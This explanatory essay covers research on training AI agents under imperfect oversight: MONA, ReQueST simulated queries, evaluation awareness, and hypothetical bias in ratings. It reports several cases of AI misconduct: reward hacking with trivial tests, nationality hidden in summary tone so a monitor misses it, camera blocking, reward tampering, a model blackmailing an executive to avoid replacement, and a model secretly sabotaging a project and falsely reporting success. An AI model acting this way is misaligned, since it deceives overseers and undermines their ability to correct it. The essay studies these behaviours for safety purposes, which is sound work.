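In the programming environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had held back.

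In the loan environment, the same model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The "correct" decisions were deliberately biased. Welsh applicants were always accepted and English ones always rejected, which matched the applicants' finances 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

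The agent with ordinary training scored above that limit while its monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it described the same figures as "leaving very little disposable income". Switching nationalities sharply reduced this agent's score but didn't change the MONA agent's score, which was about 0.4.

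The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that, in the original results, a neural network with ordinary training did this in 91.5% of episodes. A network trained with MONA never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent stopped doing so.

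### How accurate does approval have to be?

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated approval instead of collecting it from people. They worked out the exact future value of each situation for an agent that behaved as intended, which simulated a rater with perfect foresight. They then added random errors of increasing size.

An agent that looked only one step ahead failed at the task more often as the errors in the approval grew. Counting rewards over a few more steps helped, because the agent depended less on the approval. But if it looked too far ahead, it found the trick with the camera. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent usually succeeded without cheating. Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

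People's mistakes may be harder to cope with than random errors, because if every rater underestimates the same risk, the errors all push the agent in one direction. In a real task, the developer also wouldn't know which horizon was safe, because finding a safe one in Camera Dropbox required knowing what cheating looked like.

### When rolled-out outcomes brought the cheating back

A developer might improve on a rater's guess by playing out the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in their loan experiment. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that was not being trained made the loan decision, and the score of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent still looked only one step ahead and could not coordinate with its later decisions.

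It still learned to use nationality, writing warmer summaries for Welsh applicants and harsher ones for English applicants, and the frozen model accepted or rejected the applicants accordingly. This required no code, because an encouraging summary sways most readers. Ordinary training had begun similarly, with summaries that worked on an untrained decision-maker. That agent only later developed signals that it could read better than the frozen model could.

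Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results. They cite this experiment as a concrete example of how the hindsight feedback in RLHS could fail.

### Does one condition explain both results?

Ratings may be reliable only if the system doesn't control the information its rater relies on. This would explain most of the results. In the shopping task, the chatbot was the customer's only source of information about the features until the customer could rate with hindsight. In the dishwasher case, the chatbot still controlled whether the customer heard about the cheaper model. The programming agent wrote the tests that graded its own program, and the agent in Camera Dropbox hid boxes from the camera.

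It does not explain the loan experiment with the frozen model. In that experiment, the score compared an actual decision with a correct answer that the agent could not change, so nobody had false information about the outcome. The agent's summary did lead to the decision that earned the reward. The problem was that the reward favoured decisions based on nationality, which the researchers did not want.

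Training did not reward the agent for hiding its use of nationality from the monitor, though a defender of the single condition could cite the hiding as evidence that the agent controlled some of the rater's information. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, and the agent under ordinary training still conveyed nationality through tone. The MONA agent could have hidden nationality in the same way but had nothing to gain, because its summaries got no credit for the decision.

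Hindsight therefore also requires that a good score means a good outcome. The shopping task met this requirement almost perfectly, since a customer who needs 8K resolution and gets it at the lowest price has what they asked for. If the score had instead measured the store's profit, training with even a perfectly accurate simulator would have led the chatbot to sell people expensive televisions.

Predictions don't solve the problem if they are about the wrong outcome. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a rater who uses a prediction market to forecast how well each loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. The rater would then approve the summary without understanding what was wrong with it.

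They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The rater predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The rater predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a market or a research team, makes the prediction.
4. The rater finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting score.
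5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS is closest to the fourth, with a simulated customer in the rater's place. The danger with this approach is that an agent can influence whoever finishes the task. A shopping chatbot is supposed to influence what the customer buys, so this does no harm as long as the score reflects what the customer needs.

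Two changes to these experiments would test the explanation. If the correct loan decisions depended only on finances, rolling out the frozen model should no longer teach the agent to use nationality. If the shopping simulator read the chatbot's claims and treated them as true, the chatbot should start making false claims again, even though raters still saw an outcome.

The remaining disagreement is about how often developers can trust their measure of a good outcome. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with future systems whose strategies people can't follow, where a surprisingly good result might be a discovery or a trick. They would rather rely on foresight and use other methods to help raters resist persuasion. When the question is a television's resolution, hindsight is the better choice because the outcome is easy to define and the customer is easy to mislead.

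### Hindsight from real environments

Some recent methods for training agents show the evaluator what an action did. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model scores the same recorded action twice, once with the information available beforehand and once with the result added. In a simulated household, for example, the result might be a message that the agent has picked up an apple from a cabinet.

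*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) similarly gives a "hindsight teacher" both the original task and the observed consequence, then trains the agent towards the teacher's probabilities. Both methods use the information that a rater in MONA is supposed to do without.

In a text-based household with fixed rules, the agent cannot forge the message about the apple, but an assistant working on a real computer might be able to tamper with the log its evaluator reads. A simulator that never receives the assistant's changes avoids this problem, but it may miss consequences that would have appeared on the real computer.

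A third possibility is to carry out the action, observe its real consequences and then undo it. In a diagnostic test, *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* has the agent try an action, records the result and restores the environment to its earlier state. The teacher then chooses its own action. This method suits software that can return to a saved state, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read.

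### What approval costs

An agent that gets no credit for later rewards will usually collect fewer of them, but that isn't always bad. The extra reward from ordinary training came from useless tests in the programming task and from discrimination in the loan task.

Rating actions without seeing their consequences works poorly when the best action looks like a mistake. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert commentators and later proved brilliant. A rater who couldn't see how the game turned out would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

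They also prove two results about what MONA can achieve in principle. If approval equals the exact future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval equals the exact future reward under an expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, whereas an agent that copied the expert could only match them. Both results assume a rater who already knows how every action turns out, and the proofs don't show how a rater could gain that foresight.

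Performance fell sharply in the one experiment that replaced perfect foresight with a learned rater. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* based approval on two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, so much of the gap may come from too little training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to block a camera.

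Another drawback is the time that rating takes. MONA gives no protection within a single step. For example, a programming agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The steps therefore have to be small enough for a rater to judge accurately, but smaller steps require more ratings. Raters can also put more work into each rating by commissioning research or asking the agent to explain its action, although an explanation gives the agent another opportunity to persuade them.

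Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and that developers should improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training an ordinary agent against such a monitor could teach the agent to evade it, as happened with the detector in REALab.

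## Can behaviour that never happened be shown realistically?

Developers can generate a video or transcript of the behaviour for people to rate, so that raters don't have to imagine what an action would do. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they simulated the outcome of shopping advice. But a generated scene may be too distorted to judge. If a language model is choosing the actions, it may also recognise that the scene is unreal and act differently than it would in real use.

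*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). An agent that learns by trial and error has to drive off the road to learn that it shouldn't, whereas an agent trained with ReQueST learns this from ratings of imagined accidents.

### From recordings to a trained agent

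The method has five steps.

1. Record an agent moving around the training environment, and train a model on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. This dynamics model serves as a learned simulator. A second model learns which starting states are likely.
2. Use these models to construct a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions that would be informative to rate.
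3. Ask the user to label each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, and average their predictions to get a reward model. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
5. Deploy an agent that tries out plans in the simulator and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward.

Each label has a fixed reward, and the reward model weights these rewards by the labels' predicted probabilities. In one task, good steps earned 1, neutral steps 0 and unsafe steps −10. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe would score 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent would avoid it.

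During steps 2 to 4 the agent does nothing in the real environment, so it cannot tamper with the user or the stored labels. The first step is less safe, because Reddy and colleagues mostly collected recordings from random movement, which can lead an agent into danger. They suggest using safe demonstrations instead, or at least reusing one simulator for many tasks.

### Four reasons to ask about a trajectory

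Ideally, the user would label whichever trajectory would most improve the final agent, but calculating that is impractical. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler goals, and each round produces one trajectory for each goal:

- **Uncertainty:** the networks disagree most about how to label the trajectory.
- **High predicted reward:** the reward model rates the trajectory very highly. If the user disagrees, the label corrects an error that the agent would otherwise have exploited.
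- **Low predicted reward:** the reward model considers the trajectory dangerous. These queries supply examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary experience may rarely include.
- **Novelty:** the trajectory differs as much as possible from those the user has already labelled.

A search for extreme trajectories can produce nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the map. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

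J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how well the trajectory meets the current goal and p(τ) is its probability according to the learned models. The constant λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose a car that jumps across the map has J = 5 and log p = −20, while a car that skids off a bend has J = 3 and log p = −5. With λ = 0, the jump wins by 5 to 3. With λ = 0.2, it scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the skid scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the user sees the skid.

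### A trap that the agent had never visited

In the first sequential task, an agent moved around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during the test, so in the test it had to get around the trap. A program given the locations of both regions simulated the user.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two agents that asked only about states they had reached in the training environment. One pursued the highest predicted reward and the other moved at random. These agents' reward models recognised none of the unsafe states. In the test, the agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time and never completed the task. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

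The high-reward queries also corrected an error in the reward model before any agent acted on it. The initial demonstrations showed the agent moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the early model predicted even higher rewards for points further in that direction. ReQueST queried points in the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

These results required λ = 0. Each query in this task was a single move from the starting corner to another point. A real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's width, so no realistic query could have shown the trap. With λ = 0, a query could jump anywhere. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a check in which unrealistic queries should work best. A program can also easily label an impossible jump, since it only needs the coordinates of the jump's endpoint.

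In Car Racing, a video game that shows the track from above, fully feasible behaviour worked best. The states in this game are images, and most changes to an image stop it from looking like a road. With λ = 0, one novelty query went into the white void beyond the edge of the map. Even high values of λ produced incomprehensible clips. The researchers therefore started each clip from a real image and made every later image follow the dynamics model's predictions, a setting they call λ = ∞.

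The two tasks also differed in what the agent needed to learn. The racing tracks were similar in training and testing, so there was less to gain from impossible scenes. A program labelled these clips too, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it would have been for a person to label the stranger ones.

Unusual queries are useful mainly when real experience leaves out something important. Reddy and colleagues also tested their reward models for navigation and handwritten digit recognition under the same conditions as in training, where ReQueST did no better than learning from real examples and sometimes did worse.

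### Apples, cliffs and human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried ReQueST with real people in a 3D arena seen from the agent's point of view. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours (160 person-hours in total) to provide recordings for the simulator. They were told to stay safe. Rating took only ten hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed the results of random actions. The next 200 showed behaviour that the reward model predicted would be very good or very bad.

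The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true rewards, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings of falls and repeated the whole procedure, the final agent was about as safe as before.

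Another version tested whether agents would tamper with their rewards. As in REALab, two movable blocks carried the reward signal, and contractors gave the lowest rating whenever the agent came close to one. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, collected the inflated rewards and hardly learned the task. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, although it sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

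ReQueST had two advantages here. Its rewards came from a model trained on people's ratings of generated video, so moving a block couldn't change the rewards, and the raters had also marked the blocks as dangerous. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. Rahtz and colleagues point out that the second advantage depends on people recognising tampering, which they may not be able to do with more capable systems.

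### What the raters saw

The generated video had obvious faults. Apples flickered in and out as the agent moved, and longer scenes sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If the blocks weren't visible at the start of a clip, the simulator generated some in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent where the blocks would usually be in view.

Contractors had to draw a zero if they couldn't tell what was happening. They had to ignore an apple that was partly transparent or missing a piece, and treat an apple as new if it vanished and came back. Some contractors also reported mild motion sickness because the interface was slow to respond.

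These faults carried over into the agent's behaviour. The predicted rewards fluctuated as imagined apples faded in and out, and the reward model occasionally didn't respond to an apple in plain view. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the poor video caused most of these errors, though they can't rule out inconsistent ratings.

Another problem came from a bonus that the researchers had programmed themselves. The agent received it when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which normally meant that the agent had eaten an apple. The agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

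In principle, a developer could run the finished agent in the learned simulator to check its behaviour before deployment. Rahtz and colleagues' simulator was not accurate enough for this and didn't stay coherent for a whole episode. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent performed in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application. More recordings improved the simulator, but the gains levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories, so Rahtz and colleagues blame its design more than a shortage of data.

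### A person drives through the simulation

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) returned to Car Racing and trained a simulator on 600 recorded drives. A person then produced the behaviour to be rated by driving in the simulator with the arrow keys, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose. All the clips for rating came from ten drives of about 30 seconds each.

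This took five minutes. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip, so the rater would have spent about 242 minutes waiting for the 75 clips its best model used. The human drives were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a measure of diversity compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's clips. With the same kind of labels, agents trained on the human drives earned higher returns, although the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06).

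Having a person drive largely removes the need to choose λ. The simulator generates each image from the driver's actions, and the driver decides which situations are worth exploring. However, drivers explore only the situations they think of. ReQueST's high-reward queries are meant to expose mistakes in the reward model, and a driver may not know where those are. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of ReQueST afterwards if there is enough computing time.

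### Preferences with reasons

Raters then compared pairs of clips from the simulated drives. They judged whether each clip was safe and picked a favourite only if both were. If just one clip was safe, the reward model's target probability of preferring it was 1. If both were safe, the target for the favourite was 0.75.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. No finite gap gives a preference of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips apart. The reward model therefore separates safe driving from unsafe driving more sharply than fast driving from slow.

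The resulting car slowed for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without reasons, but it covered less new track than the fastest of them. When a second person rated the same clips, the car trained on their answers stayed off the grass entirely and earned an average return of about 2,086. A standard agent with access to the true rewards reached about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

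Many clips were still hard to judge. Both raters skipped 172 of the 600 comparisons because of simulator errors, ambiguous driving or combinations that the rating rules didn't handle well. When both raters answered, they disagreed 2% of the time if at least one clip was unsafe and 23% of the time if both were safe. Skipping keeps bad labels out of the data, but if the simulator fails most often in unusual situations, skipping also leaves the reward model with few labels for them.

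A crude simulation can be good enough. With only 25 recorded drives, the simulator could barely reproduce a bend, but the car trained with safety reasons lost little performance and mostly stayed on the road. The images presumably still showed the difference between grey road and green grass, which the ratings mainly depended on. With ten recordings, the simulator was too poor for planning and the car could barely drive. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass.

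### Does a model behave differently when it suspects a test?

In these experiments, an optimiser, a random process or a person produced the clips, so no agent could behave well just for the rater. A language model that proposes the actions could. If it behaves well only when it can tell that its actions won't be carried out, raters will see good behaviour and training will have nothing to correct.

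Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found the largest difference of this kind. In a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 managed an email account and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace the model. In each of 500 runs, the researchers told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before acting.

| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Rate of blackmail |
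|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No stated conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

This works out at about 59 cases of blackmail in the 107 runs that the model classified as real, and 21 in the 324 that it classified as a test. But the researchers didn't assign these classifications at random, so whatever led the model to classify a situation as real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

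A more recent result is less clear. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a fictional research project that included an experiment it had objected to. In 11 of 20 runs, the model secretly sabotaged the work, for example by replacing a data file with zeros and reporting that the run had succeeded. In 12 runs, it mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation. It sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and four of the other eight (50%), but with so few runs the difference means very little. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests since 2025.

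A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench*. In the second case, raters would penalise behaviour that might never occur in real use.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with that recognition. In one model, strengthening this activity reduced a measure of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%, while weakening it left the score almost unchanged. In a second model, both changes lowered the score. If the models had been hiding their tendencies because they suspected a test, weakening the suspicion should have raised the scores. The results suggest that awareness of a test can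 change behaviour, but that it did not distort the original measurements much.

### How easily can models tell?

Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best. These results don't show how often models consider the question when nobody asks them.

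Models may contain information about whether they are being evaluated even if their output never mentions it. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

Telling a model that the situation is real only partly helps. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated when their instructions described a real deployment. Prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised the estimates further.

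Wording also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model built to reveal its evaluation awareness through a marker in its output. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest that the second statement leaves room for doubt because a developer can still evaluate a deployed system.

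Some scenarios may look like tests however well a developer builds them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. More realistic files and emails can reduce suspicion of the environment. But if people don't yet give models a certain kind of high-stakes task, a model with that information has good reason to doubt any request to perform it.

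This is another form of the realism trade-off in ReQueST. The most informative hypotheticals are often dangerous situations that rarely occur, and their rarity can reveal that they aren't real. ReQueST could show a simulated user a point inside the trap without affecting how any agent behaved, but a language model placed in an equally unlikely situation might change its behaviour because the situation is so unlikely.

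### Sampling both actions in the same situation

Suppose an assistant reveals a client's private address in 4% of its replies to real emails but never in tests it can recognise. Overseers who rated only the tests would never see the leak, so training could not discourage it. Decoupled approval avoids much of this problem because the policy chooses the query action and the executed action in the same real situation.

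Now suppose the developer samples two replies to each real email, then tosses a coin to decide which to send and which to show the rater. About 4% of the rated replies will contain the leak. As with Christiano's unpredictable coin, the assistant can't behave well only in the replies that will be rated, because the coin is tossed after both replies are written.

This works only if the two requests are identical. If the developer marked one as "for rating only", the assistant could treat it differently. The situation also has to be real. If both replies came from an artificial test, they would represent the assistant's behaviour in that test equally well, but might not represent its behaviour with clients.

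Using ordinary situations means giving up ReQueST's search for rare failures, which a random sample of replies can easily miss.

### Rerunning real conversations

OpenAI researchers tested a similar way of keeping the situation real, though they used it to predict misbehaviour before release rather than to train models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply, which no user received.

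They then asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or came from evaluations. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each type of traditional evaluation as evaluations, and 5.38% of real traffic. It classified the rerun conversations as evaluations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic. An unexecuted reply can therefore look almost entirely natural to a model if everything before it really happened.

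The reruns also helped to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one release to the next. They were right 84% of the time for kinds whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. On the categories where the researchers could compare the reruns with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the reruns were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The reruns predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the rerun environment and the live product, and fewer to the use of conversations from an older model.

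These differences become harder to avoid when a model uses tools. A chat reply can stand alone, but an agent that edits files or sends network requests needs to see the results of its actions. Researchers can't provide those results in a rerun by giving an unreleased model access to live systems, since it might cause the harm they want to predict.

The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. But they had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the judge's instructions,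 so the result applies to that judge. A more capable model, or one that has taken hundreds of actions in the simulated environment, might still detect a difference.

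## Do people rate as carefully when nothing depends on it?

A rater who knows that nobody will receive the reply may treat a rerun conversation differently from a live one, even if it looks real in every detail. A user might sincerely approve an imaginary holiday that they would have turned down if they had to pay for it. A hired annotator might stop reading closely because the work is dull or seems pointless. Paying for accuracy may help the bored annotator, but it can't help the user know how they would feel if they had to pay for the holiday.

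Most of the evidence on hypothetical choices comes from economists and psychologists who studied purchases, votes and moral dilemmas. Applying it to ratings of AI systems requires extrapolation, which is safer in some cases than in others.

### What people say they would pay

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between people's answers when a choice is imaginary and when it has real consequences. A typical study asks one group what they would pay for something and has another group actually pay. Kanya and colleagues (2019) reviewed 159 such comparisons from 50 papers. Stated payments averaged 3.2 times actual ones, but the ratio ranged from 0.7 to 11.8. Their pooled estimate was lower, at 1.79 times, so someone who says they would pay $100 would typically pay about $56.

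Other reviews give different figures. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* draws on 462 observations from 87 studies and finds that people say they would pay twice as much as they actually do. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) put the average overstatement at only about 21%. These estimates are too far apart for a developer to correct users' ratings of imaginary purchases by dividing them by a standard number.

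*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists recent studies in which real stakes made no significant difference to people's average patience, willingness to take risks or scores on a reasoning test. Fitzgerald thinks some economists are wrong to treat such results as a reason to stop paying for real choices. His argument matters for AI training because training depends on differences between ratings.

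Suppose users who will have to pay for a train ticket rate a standard seat 7 and a first-class seat 5. If nobody will buy the ticket, they might rate the seats 9 and 7. Both ratings rise by two points, so the standard seat keeps its two-point lead and training would favour it just as strongly. A bonus added to every rating cancels out in decoupled approval for the same reason. But suppose that when nobody will buy the ticket, users instead rate the standard seat 5 and the first-class seat 7. The average is 6 in both conditions, so a study that compared only averages would find no bias, yet the assistant would learn to buy first-class tickets.

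Fitzgerald expresses this with a standard regression,

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS,

where Y is the rating, D is 1 for first class and 0 for standard, and S is 1 if the choice is hypothetical and 0 if it is real. The usual test measures β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who rated first class. Only β₃ shows whether hypothetical stakes change the comparison between the seats. In the second example, β₂ is −2 and β₃ is 4, so with half the people rating each seat the usual test gives −2 + 2 = 0. When Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that allowed him to estimate both quantities, they often led to different conclusions and sometimes had opposite signs.

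Researchers often try to reduce the bias with a technique called cheap talk. They tell people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, and ask them to answer as if the choice were real. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, examined twelve studies that had tested such warnings and published their wording. Only three found the warning effective, and four had mixed results. The warnings seem to work best on people who don't know the product well. A developer could easily add one to the instructions for raters, but shouldn't rely on it.

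### One mouse or five

Money is only one of the things at stake when an AI system acts. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared what people say they would do in a moral dilemma with what they actually do. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

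Of the students who read the description, 34% said they would let the five mice receive the shock. Only 16% of those in the room made that choice. A prediction based on the written answers would have put the share who would not intervene at about twice the actual figure.

All the students had also judged ten written dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. These judgements predicted what students said about the imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no association). For the real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. But students who favoured saving the larger number pressed the button faster and felt less doubt and discomfort.

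The finding that answers to the dilemmas did not predict behaviour is less certain than the difference between 34% and 16%. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) defend the finding by calculating that their study had at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one for imaginary mice. But the published result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real mice, which includes 2.14, the estimate for the imaginary mice. The timing may also have mattered, because the question about imaginary mice came straight after the ten dilemmas, while the laboratory session with real mice came one or two weeks later.

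The students in the room also weren't sure that their choice was real. Afterwards, they reported having been 55% certain, on average, that no mouse would receive a shock. Their behaviour still differed from the written answers, so people may treat a choice as real even when they aren't certain it will have consequences.

### Judging someone else's action

Buyers and the students in the mouse experiment had to say what they would do, whereas a rater usually judges what an AI system did or proposes to do. People can be poor at predicting their own behaviour and still recognise a bad action by somebody else. The mouse experiment mixed the two kinds of question, since the ten dilemmas were about how appropriate an action was, while students in the laboratory had to act. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019), a commentary on the study, also discusses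 the gap between judgement and behaviour.

Whether an action is carried out matters most when the rater would bear its cost. If an assistant proposes a $3,000 holiday to its user, the user's rating is close to a statement of what they would pay, and the economic evidence suggests that it will be too generous if no booking follows. An annotator hired to compare two holiday plans for a stranger won't pay for either, even if the stranger takes the trip, so discarding the plans removes no personal cost that would have restrained the annotator. The annotator may still misjudge what the stranger can afford, but would make the same mistake if the plans were real.

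### A vote that might not count

Economists call a survey question consequential if people believe their answer might affect something they care about. If it can't affect anything, every answer leaves them equally well off, so economic theory gives no reason to expect a truthful one. If it has some chance of mattering, and the question is a yes-or-no one with no side effects, answering truthfully is best for them however small that chance is.

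Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, tested this at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 for a ticket stub from a famous baseball game. If more than half voted yes, the experimenter rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether the result would count. One group voted knowing the result would always count, and another knowing it never would.

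| Chance that a yes result would count | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |

The share of yes votes hardly changed between a 100% and a 20% chance, then jumped when the chance fell to zero. Answers in the zero-chance group were also noisier, after allowing for age, income and whether the voter was a dealer. The jump was only moderately significant (p = 0.04). With about 50 people in most groups, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference between the 20% and 80% groups.

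In two other groups, if the vote came out yes, everyone would get the stub, but the die decided whether they had to pay for it. When there was an 80% chance of getting it free, 71.4% voted yes. People who wouldn't have paid $10 had a reason to say they would. A question with real consequences can therefore still encourage false answers if the answer also affects something else.

Annotators want to keep their jobs. If a developer checks whether they agree with its own researchers, as OpenAI did, they have a reason to choose the reply the researchers would choose, even if they prefer the other one.

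### Does a rating of a discarded answer count?

When an annotator compares two replies that nobody will receive, the choice has no effect on the person who wrote the prompt, but it can still affect what the trained model says to millions of other people. Ratings that train a deployed system can therefore be consequential in the economists' sense, unlike ratings that a developer collects for practice and then throws away.

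The annotator also has to believe this and care about it. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, note that surveys often fail to convince people that their answers matter. A field experiment in *Truth in Consequentiality* suggests that truthful answers are possible if people see more than a weak chance of influencing policy, whereas the theory requires only "any chance at all". A single ranking probably makes little difference among the tens of thousands that train a reward model.

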